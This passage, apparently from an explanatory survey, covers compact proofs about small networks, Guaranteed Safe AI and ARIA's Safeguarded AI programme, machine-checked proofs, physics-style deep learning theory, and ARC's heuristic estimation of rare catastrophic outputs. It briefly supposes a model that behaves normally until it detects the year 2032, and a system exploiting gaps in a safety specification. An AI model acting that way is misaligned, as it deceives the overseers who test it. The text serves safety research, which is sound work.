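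They reduced the cases to pairs of numbers by using what they had learned about the attention weights. If the third number is well below the largest, the model gives it so little weight that the proof can assume the worst-case value for it. The correction in the third proof addresses the same weakness as in the interval example, where bounding two terms separately lets a number they share take two values at once. Moving the average of one term into the other removes much of the error and doubles the proven accuracy.

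Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the values that a proof needs but their explanation of the model doesn't supply. The first proof needs about a billion such values (64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs), the second about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore went with more understanding. Part of this relation is built in, because the researchers devised the short proofs from the explanation. Comparing models under the same proof strategy gives more independent evidence. The bound was tighter for models that fit the explanation better, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation.

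The method also tests explanations of how a network works. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. Earlier explanations of these networks had missed much of their internal structure. Proofs based on a fuller explanation succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those for which the proofs failed turned out to work in some other way. A failed proof can therefore alert interpretability researchers that an explanation doesn't fit a network, which they could miss if they relied on the explanation being plausible.

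Two obstacles have limited compact proofs to toy models. The first is that people have had to write each proof by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes building the proofs from features extracted automatically by a second trained network. The second is the computation needed to check a proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, and aims for a bound that takes computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas running the network on every input takes computation proportional to their product.

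The harder obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Their explanation of each component leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. The remainder stayed small when they simplified the product of several weight matrices as a whole. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

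The sum of 256 random signs from the earlier worked example shows why this happens. The sum is typically about 16 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 256. In a deep network the excess also multiplies from layer to layer. *BlockCert* gives a formula that multiplies the error in each block of layers by the most that the later blocks can amplify it. If every block can at most double a difference, an error in the first of 30 blocks may grow more than 500 million times. The formula avoids this kind of growth only if no block amplifies differences.

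Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors stay small in practice often has no short explanation. If so, even a complete understanding of what a network has learned would not be enough for a short proof. They suggest replacing proofs about the worst case with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

All of these proofs concern properties that are easy to write down, such as giving the largest of four numbers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider how one might prove that an AI system is safe in the world. Their proposal has three components:

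- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or some other certificate that people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model might include the equations for current in the lines and possible equipment failures. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below some limit. The verifier can check a control program that the AI has written, which is much easier than checking the AI itself because nobody has to prove anything about a network with billions of weights.

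Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as the builders of other critical systems do.

Critics object that only the verifier can be proved correct. The accuracy of a world model is an empirical question. If the grid model omits that operators sometimes silence alarms, the theorem still holds for the model but may fail for the grid. Specifications are also hard to get right, because people disagree about what counts as harm, and a system that optimizes within a specification is likely to find whatever the specification fails to forbid. Even sympathetic researchers have moved away from the word "guarantee". The newsletter "Progress in GSAI" changed its name in late 2025. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) explains that the newsletter's author still likes the proposal but finds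 it "very scifi", and that "guarantee" does not suggest several imperfect layers of defence.

Proponents reply that a world model need not be exact if it allows for enough possibilities. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she calls for models that can represent unknown probabilities as well as known ones. A specification could then limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. While the system runs, a monitor would check whether observations still fit the model.

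This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers already have tested models and know most of the ways equipment fails. It is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because no one has a model of what those people will do with its advice. The monitor helps only if the mismatch shows up before the damage.

ARIA has changed its plans. The original aim, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained why it had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would have won, and expected general-purpose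 models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone into tools for producing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The programme has thus moved to software and hardware, where a world model is easiest to write because a processor's manufacturer publishes what each instruction does.

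### Machine-written proofs

Until recently, proving even a modest program correct was a major undertaking. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

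Claude can make any number of mistakes in a project like this without endangering the result, because a small, trusted program called a kernel checks every step and rejects any proof that contains an error. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this checking makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

The properties came from existing tests. Many libraries have fuzz tests, short programs that feed the library many random inputs and look for crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs finish normally on every input below 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and that they do not exclude other kinds of bug.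 The proofs are much stronger than the tests but address the same question, so the specification, "does not crash", already existed.

Pure mathematics is an even better case for machine-written proof. In September 2026, Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Experts had needed months to check Wiles's original proof. A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One independent checker went through all of it in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

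The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
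4. Several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Machines did nearly all the work in the last three steps. In the first step, people had to read a formal definition and judge whether it correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because the statement is only a few lines long and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century.

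Specifications of software are longer and less settled. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Google DeepMind prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which an expert can skip, but the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine code that people have to trust. A mistake in those lines could make the result worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the system becomes the bottleneck.

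A verified compression program shows what a specification can miss. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is weaker than it looks, since a compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the program did not compress itself. According to a post on kirancodes.me, an AI agent ran the program 105 million times on test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the underlying software that every program in the language relies on.

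A computer can sometimes write the specification too. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that software generated the definitions of correctness for 1,276 translations from one proof language to another, without case-by-case human judgment. This was possible because a translation has an original to match. An AI system's behaviour in the world has no such original, so someone has to define safe behaviour mathematically before a machine can prove that a system behaves safely.

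AI may well take over the writing of compact proofs, which has been the main bottleneck, but that would solve only part of the problem for neural networks. Checking every case would still be infeasible. Each extra number in the task of Gross and colleagues multiplies the possible inputs by 64, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Faster proof-writing also wouldn't remove the compounding errors, unless the AI discovered some structure that explains why they cancel.

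Proofs that take little effort to produce also weaken the link between proving something and understanding it, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. The committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. So it now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

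Few results in deep learning theory have been machine-checked so far. In 2017 Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a theorem that deep networks of a certain type can represent functions for which shallow ones would need exponentially more neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a formal study of the field, released Lean versions of its results alongside its experiments. Machine checking should make mistakes in such proofs much rarer. It would not have settled the argument over the neural tangent kernel, though, because critics of that theory accept the proofs but doubt that real networks satisfy the assumptions.

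## The case for physics-style effective theory

When critics doubt that real networks satisfy a theorem's assumptions, an experiment might resolve the doubt in a way that a better proof can't. This is why theorists who take a physics-style approach check their approximations against real networks.

Simon and colleagues set out this position at length in April 2026. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging and that it will resemble mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. In training, the weights move and the gradients play the part of forces. They call the theory learning mechanics and give five lines of evidence for it:

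1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and the solutions resemble what real networks do.
2. Networks become easier to analyse as their width or depth goes to infinity.
3. Simple empirical laws describe some large-scale measurements, such as the loss on new data.
4. Theorists can work out how settings such as the learning rate affect training, separately from everything else.
5. Different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

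The last of these matters because a theory would be of little use if every network needed its own. It is also the least settled, since how similar two networks look internally depends on the researcher's choice of similarity measure.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it starts from the rules of training, so theorists must eventually derive any assumptions they make. "Humble" means that theorists should say where it stops working. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the networks people care about. This fits their preference for "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

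Proponents of effective theory are optimistic mainly because experimenters can measure everything in a network, then change one setting and train again. Experiments are this easy in few other sciences, and they let theorists test an approximation they can't justify mathematically by comparing it directly with the network it approximates.

Roberts and Yaida had already applied this approach to deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook based on research with Boris Hanin. They compare deep learning with the steam engine. Thermodynamics began as an attempt to understand and improve steam engines, and physicists derived its laws from the motion of molecules only much later. Roberts and Yaida write that when a theory can't be both accurate and easy to solve, accuracy has to come first. Although their tradition depends on experiment, they left their experimental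 checks out of the book. They explain that anyone can easily verify a formula with modern software, and that a plot of two overlapping curves teaches the reader little.

### Why physicists settle for averages

Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, review work that applies the physics of randomly varying fields to the functions that networks learn. They argue that an exact theory of a trained network may be impossible, because a solution that is easy to compute seems to rule out what makes the network powerful. If a simple linear equation described every trained language model, for example, those models would be equivalent to linear ones, but researchers have studied linear models extensively and never got comparable performance from them.

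Physicists have met this problem before. A 3-SAT puzzle involves choosing true or false for many variables to satisfy many conditions, each involving three of the variables. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every such puzzle, but methods from the physics of disordered magnets accurately predict the ratio of conditions to variables at which large random puzzles become easy. This is possible because the prediction is about typical puzzles and doesn't require solving any particular one.

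This is the best argument for average-case theory, because averaging avoids an obstacle that would block any exact method. It also shows a limitation of such a theory, since someone trying to solve a particular 3-SAT puzzle or check a particular network may learn little from the typical case.

Ringel and colleagues warn that some theories of deep learning produce equations that take more computation to solve than the network takes to train. They also write only that field theory may one day accommodate a unified theory, a weaker claim than Simon and colleagues make. A related programme, singular learning theory, tries to build a similar theory of training from Bayesian statistics and the geometry of the loss, though its connection to gradient descent is still debated.

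### Signal size in a random network

Physics-style theory gives a simple answer to how large the random starting weights should be in a network of ReLU neurons. If they are too small, the signal from the input fades before it reaches the last layer, and if they are too large, it explodes.

Suppose every layer has n neurons and every weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance C/n, where C sets the overall scale. A neuron's total z in the next layer is

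z = w₁ ReLU(z₁) + w₂ ReLU(z₂) + … + wₙ ReLU(zₙ)

where z₁ to zₙ are the totals in the layer before. Let K be the variance of those earlier totals, which is their average square.

1. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms in z² average to zero. This leaves n terms, each averaging C/n times the average of ReLU(zⱼ)². The variance of z is therefore C times the average of ReLU(zⱼ)².
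2. Each earlier total is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU removes the negative half and leaves the rest alone, so the average of ReLU(zⱼ)² is K/2.
3. The new variance is therefore (C/2) × K.

Each layer multiplies the variance by C/2, so small errors in C compound:

| C | Factor per layer | Variance after 50 layers, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | less than one part in 10¹⁵ |
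| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 | unchanged |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 times larger |

Physicists call C = 2 the critical value, by analogy with the temperature at which a material changes phase. The recursion is exact at any width if we average over all random weights. But an engineer trains only one network, and its signal stays close to the average only if the layers are wide. In a finite network, the deviations accumulate with depth by an amount that depends on L/n.

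This result alone is weak evidence for the theory, because engineers already used C = 2, known as the Kaiming initialization, which came from a similar but less sophisticated calculation. Extending the recursion to new cases is a better test. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training to discourage overfitting. If 60 percent of the neurons stay on and their outputs are scaled up to compensate, the average squared output rises by a factor of 1/0.6, so the critical C should fall from 2 to 1.2. The experiments in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) sent images of digits and small photographs through deep ReLU networks with dropout. The signal passed reliably through even very deep networks at the predicted critical value, but could explode or vanish well before the last layer at other values.

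Roberts and Yaida extend the analysis to other nonlinear functions. They require the network to preserve the difference between two similar inputs as well as the size of each. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that was once the standard choice, no starting weights meet these conditions, because the constants added to each neuron's total would need a negative variance. The softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, also fails. Roberts and Yaida conclude that deep networks shouldn't use either function.

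The tanh function, which is a sigmoid shifted and stretched to pass through zero, does have a critical value, C = 1. At this value the variance falls slowly, to about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers, or 0.01 after 50 layers. At great depth, the leading behaviour of any function in the same class depends only on its first few derivatives at zero. One calculation therefore covers many different networks, which is the kind of simplification physicists look for.

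All of this describes a network before training. The signal must reach the last layer for the network to learn, but that doesn't explain what the network learns. Many current networks also contain layers that rescale the signal, so they depend less on their exact starting weights.

### Deep linear networks

To study learning, theorists need a model whose weights change. One of the simplest is a deep linear network, an ordinary network without the nonlinear functions. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix after another, so it can only compute linear functions. Training is still complicated because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

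Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this model exactly under certain conditions. They split the correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs into patterns called modes, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently.

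In a two-layer network, let a and b be the weights that the two layers give to one mode. The network reproduces the mode with strength u = ab, and the loss for that mode is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The same equation describes a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Progress is slow at first, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both are small. The mode then rises quickly and levels off at s.

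The time a network takes to learn a mode of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose one mode has strength 4 and another has strength 1, and both start at u = 0.001. The network has half learned the stronger mode at t = 1.04 and the weaker one at t = 3.45. When it has learned 99 percent of the stronger mode, it has learned only about 2 percent of the weaker one, so the network learns in stages.

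In a one-layer network, u instead changes at the rate s − u, and both modes are half learned at t = 0.69. A one-layer network can compute every function that the two-layer one can, so the stages come from depth and not from what the network can represent. This would have been difficult to establish by watching a large network train.

This solution is rigorous under its conditions. The physics-style step is the claim that real networks behave similarly. Saxe and colleagues tested it by simulating linear networks with small random initial weights, and others that used tanh. Both learned the modes in the predicted order, though with some delay. Simon and colleagues cite several later studies in which nonlinear networks often learned simpler functions before more complex ones. The physics review *Neural networks* (2023) adds that deep linear models also describe some forms of training without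 labels well, and that training choices that work for them carry over to nonlinear networks.

This is good evidence for a tendency, but it doesn't give a formula for when a real network will learn a particular thing. A photograph classifier, for example, has no agreed list of modes with known strengths.

### Lazy and rich training

Deep linear networks are simple functions of the input but complicated functions of the weights. The neural tangent kernel treats the network as linear in its weights but not in its input. This approximation holds in the infinite-width limit if the output is scaled by 1/√n, whereas scaling by 1/n lets the network learn features.

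Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training does not require great width. They took a model f, subtracted its starting output and multiplied the result by a number α:

prediction = α × (f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀))

If α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to produce the right prediction. They proved that over any fixed training time the weights move a distance proportional to 1/α, and that as α grows the predictions approach those of the linear approximation at the same rate.

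The effect appears in a linear network whose two layers share a single weight w, so that f = w² when the input is 1. Training starts at w = 1, and the correct prediction is 1, so w must satisfy α(w² − 1) = 1. With α = 30, w ends at 1.0165, and the linear approximation gives 1.0167. With α = 0.1, w ends at 3.3, but the linear approximation gives 6. In the first case, training changes the output but hardly changes its sensitivity to w. In the second, that sensitivity more than triples.

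The same thing happens in larger networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment of Chizat and colleagues in which a student network with 200 hidden neurons learns to copy a teacher network with three. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the lazy student's loss still fell, but its weights barely moved and did not cluster around those directions.

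Chizat and colleagues also found that lazy training hurts performance. Student networks with 100-dimensional inputs generalized worse as their starting weights were scaled up, which has much the same effect as raising α. Standard image classifiers did worse when trained lazily, and no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

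Theorists now use α to study other puzzles, such as grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, after a long period with little visible progress, begins to generalize. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains this as the network starting out lazy and later becoming rich. The experiments divide the learning rate by α² so that changing α changes the regime but not the initial speed of learning.

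The two standards of rigor can lead people to different decisions, as the history of the lazy limit shows. The theorems about this limit are correct, and it is much easier to analyse than the rich limit, but Simon and colleagues conclude that it is probably the wrong limit to study because it leaves out feature learning. They keep it for cases where measurements support it, such as fine-tuning (the further training of a finished language model), which recent evidence suggests is nearly lazy.

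A similar choice is still open for depth. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to a running total, theorists can divide the corrections by L or by √L as the depth L grows. Both give a well-behaved limit, but realistic networks near the two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues write that it isn't yet clear which limit is more important. Proving more about each limit wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on which one describes the networks people want to build.

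### Objections and replies

The obvious weakness of this programme, which Simon and colleagues accept, is that the models solved so far are very different from language models. Theorists have solved a few special cases that are nonlinear in both the weights and the data, but no general framework covers them. Simon and colleagues expect the work to take considerable time, but argue that theories of small parts will be useful before it is finished. Their examples include empirical scaling laws and μP, a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates as networks get wider. This is a reasonable defence of the work's usefulness, but these partial theories might never combine into a complete one.

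Sceptics also point out that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has only recently become successful, that large models have revealed regularities nobody could have seen before, and that many more people now work on the problem. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Ringel and colleagues give a reason for more caution. Engineers selected neural networks for their ability to handle complicated tasks, which makes the networks more like living things than like gases or magnets. The complexity of living things often has no simple law behind it.

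Another objection is that people mostly care about what a model can do and what goals it has, while learning mechanics deals with weights and losses. Simon and colleagues answer that several levels of study are necessary. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They hope learning mechanics will support mechanistic interpretability. For instance, many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs, and a theory of training might establish when that is true.

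Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who worked on the compact proofs described earlier, wrote in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that Simon and colleagues made a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. Chan thought that learning mechanics had so far mainly led to more learning mechanics, and that it mostly explained phenomena people already knew. Chan made an exception for rules such as μP, but noted that people could also find these by experiment or from toy models. Engineers had told Chan that academic theories of this kind had not been useful in practice for language models.

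Chan also thought the programme was less ambitious than its title. Even if it succeeds, it won't reveal the algorithm that any particular network has learned, let alone provide a rigorous way to audit that network. This objection is hard to answer because it follows from the decision to study averages.

Three days later Chan partly retracted the review in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had credited μP to one brilliant mathematician, Greg Yang, but on rereading the literature found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain. That work tracked signals layer by layer through random networks, as in the ReLU calculation above, and Yang's theorems included some of its results as special cases. Chan now saw a tradition that had made cumulative progress and had its predictions confirmed in practice, and would recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers.

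This history supports the physicists in that the approximate calculations came first and identified the right quantities, but theorems were needed to turn them into a general framework, which supports the critics. The complaint about auditing also remains unanswered. Chan still thought theorists were far from explaining why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular designs work, or which features a network will learn.

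Readers of the first review disagreed about why deep learning theory has failed to explain the best language models. One argued that theory of the learning process is now so sophisticated that, if it can't explain these models, the answer probably lies in the structure of the data. Chan was less impressed by the sophistication, because theory in 2016 was also sophisticated and turned out to be even less relevant. Simon and colleagues say that the field needs theories of both the learning process and the data. The 2016 experiment with random labels had already shown that any explanation of generalization must take into account what the network is trained to learn.

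Chan also gave an example of simpler theory doing better. Interpretability researchers had built toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. The mathematics was much easier than Yang's, but at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from this work in production. On this view, theorists should judge even a crude model by what people can do with it.

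Practical success also does not make a theory relevant to safety. A reader of the second post who had looked into μP found it interesting and possibly useful for training, but saw nothing in it that could lead to a deep understanding of whether a model is safe. Chan agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety, and had mentioned it only because it was the main evidence that deep learning theory could produce anything practical.

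## The case for formalized heuristic arguments

Chan objects that a theory of averages can't audit a particular network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to solve that problem. Its researchers want an algorithm that takes one network's weights and estimates how often that network would do something catastrophic.

They doubt that proofs or tests can provide this. Proofs about large networks seem out of reach, partly because worst-case errors compound from layer to layer, as Gross and colleagues found. Tests miss rare events, so a network that fails on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass a million random tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure could be absent from every test and then become common.

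The Alignment Research Center's alternative to sampling is to reason from the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million, and the network's structure makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million.

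The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A usable algorithm therefore needs a way to revise its estimate when someone points out a connection between conditions that it left out.

### What a heuristic estimator does

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. In their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, Christiano and colleagues proposed a similar tool for estimates, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a number. If the list contains no argument about how two quantities X and Y are related, the estimator uses the average of X times the average of Y as its estimate of the average of XY.

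For example, let a, b and c be fair random bits. One gate in a circuit outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and another outputs 1 if a and c are both 1. Each gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so the default estimate of the probability that both output 1 is 1/16. Someone supplies the argument that the gates share the input a. The estimator calculates the covariance this causes, which is also 1/16, and raises its estimate to 1/8, the exact answer. If the second gate instead required a to be 0, the default estimate would still be 1/16, but the argument would lower it to zero.

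Christiano and colleagues list properties that a sensible estimator should have. One is linearity, meaning that the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the estimates for X and Y. Another is respect for proofs. If one of the arguments proves that X is at least zero, the estimate for X must not be negative, whatever the other arguments are. They knew of no estimator with every property on their list. Their main open problem was to find one that accepts sound uses of the presumption of independence but not spurious arguments.

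Unlike a proof, the estimate can change with every new argument, so someone who wanted a network to look safe could supply only the arguments that lower the estimated risk. The estimate also has no error bound. But the estimator can always give an answer, even when nobody can find a proof.

### Cumulant propagation

The most developed method of this kind is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in an appendix to the 2022 paper. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is, and fourth-order cumulants roughly measure how heavy its tails are. Both can involve several neurons at once. All cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian, so a list of cumulants describes a distribution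 as a Gaussian plus corrections.

To estimate a network's average output, the algorithm works through the layers in order:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. It calculates how the weights change them. This step is exact. The new means use each weight once, the new covariances use the weights twice, and so on.
3. It estimates how the nonlinear function changes them, using the first few terms of a series.
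4. It discards all cumulants above some chosen order K.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer, then returns the means at the output.

The calculation never runs the network on an input. It averages over inputs while keeping the weights of one particular network, whereas Roberts and Yaida's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* fixes the input and averages over random weights in its calculation for ReLU networks.

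Take a neuron that computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and outputs h = ReLU(z), where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The mean of z is 0 and its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so the higher cumulants of z are zero.
2. ReLU replaces the negative half of the distribution with zero. The mean of h is 1/√(2π), or 0.399.
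3. The average of h² is half the average of z², or 0.5. The variance of h is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
4. The distribution of h is not Gaussian, because half of it sits at zero and the rest trails off to the right. Its third cumulant is 0.326 and its fourth is 0.280. With K = 2, the algorithm discards both.

The mean and variance are exact so far, and the error first appears in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron computes z′ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, which is independent of z, and outputs h′ = ReLU(z′). A neuron in the next layer computes s = h − h′, which has mean 0 and variance 0.682. With K = 2, the algorithm treats s as Gaussian and estimates the average of ReLU(s) as 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329. The exact average is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is 17 percent too high. The third cumulants of h and h′ cancel in s, but the fourth cumulants add, and correcting for them lowers the estimate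 to 0.313.

Two neurons are a hard case for this method. A neuron in a wide network sums many small terms, so by the central limit theorem the result is closer to Gaussian. If s were the sum of 128 independent pairs like this one, the K = 2 estimate would be only about 0.04 percent too high.

However, greater width doesn't reduce every error, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The series in step 3 contains powers of the covariance between two neurons' totals. For two different neurons in a random network of width n, this covariance is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is about 1 at any width. In the example above, the first two terms of the series give a variance of 0.330 for h instead of 0.341, and making the network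 wider would not close the gap.

Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms more accurately, and when K is odd they also track one number that summarizes the next order. When they left out these two changes, the squared error stopped falling as the network got wider. They found both changes through the error analysis for their theorems, so rigorous work improved a heuristic method.

### The matching sampling principle

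For years ARC had no standard for judging whether an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, the matching sampling principle. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, some estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time without relying on sampling.

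More exactly, for every network design there should be an estimator, and for every choice of weights an explanation, such that

average squared error of the estimate ≤ (variance of the output) / N

whenever the estimator can use about as much computation as N runs of the network. The explanation is a string of data that describes the network's structure, and its length can be at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights.

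This alone would be too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just state the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts. There are usually far too many contexts for an explanation of limited length to list all the answers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows an explanation to be as long as the network because it doesn't expect anyone to read it. ARC thinks that networks contain structure too complicated for people to understand fully, and that the explanation may be as incomprehensible as the weights, but only the estimator has to be able to use it. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, treated a short proof as a sign of understanding. ARC gives up that kind of understanding so that the explanation can be long enough to cover every detail the network has learned. The limit on length still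 rules out a table of the network's outputs, since even 100-bit inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. The estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator applies those results only to the 100 inputs it checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest of the 1,048,576, so it returns about 0.0001. It can return 1 only if the explanation includes a reason for the pattern.

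This makes it surprising that such an estimator could match sampling. ARC's argument uses a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output should be 0.5 by default but is really 0.49. Sampling would need about 10,000 random runs to detect the difference. ARC considers two possible causes. Parts of the circuit might share inputs, and the estimator can correct for this if the explanation includes it. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and by chance 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Nothing explains that percentage, but if the explanation shows that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases in less time than 10,000 runs would take.

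The argument assumes that a gap too large to be chance always has a structural cause. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, if random circuits that rearrange the 16 possible 4-bit strings behave like random rearrangements, the probability that one leaves every string in place is about 1 in 21 trillion. Someone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the programme from June 2026, acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it.

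Wu and colleagues note that the principle would, for example, allow us to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses.

### Random networks

The strongest evidence for the programme so far is a May 2026 result from Wu and colleagues, who compared cumulant propagation with sampling on networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

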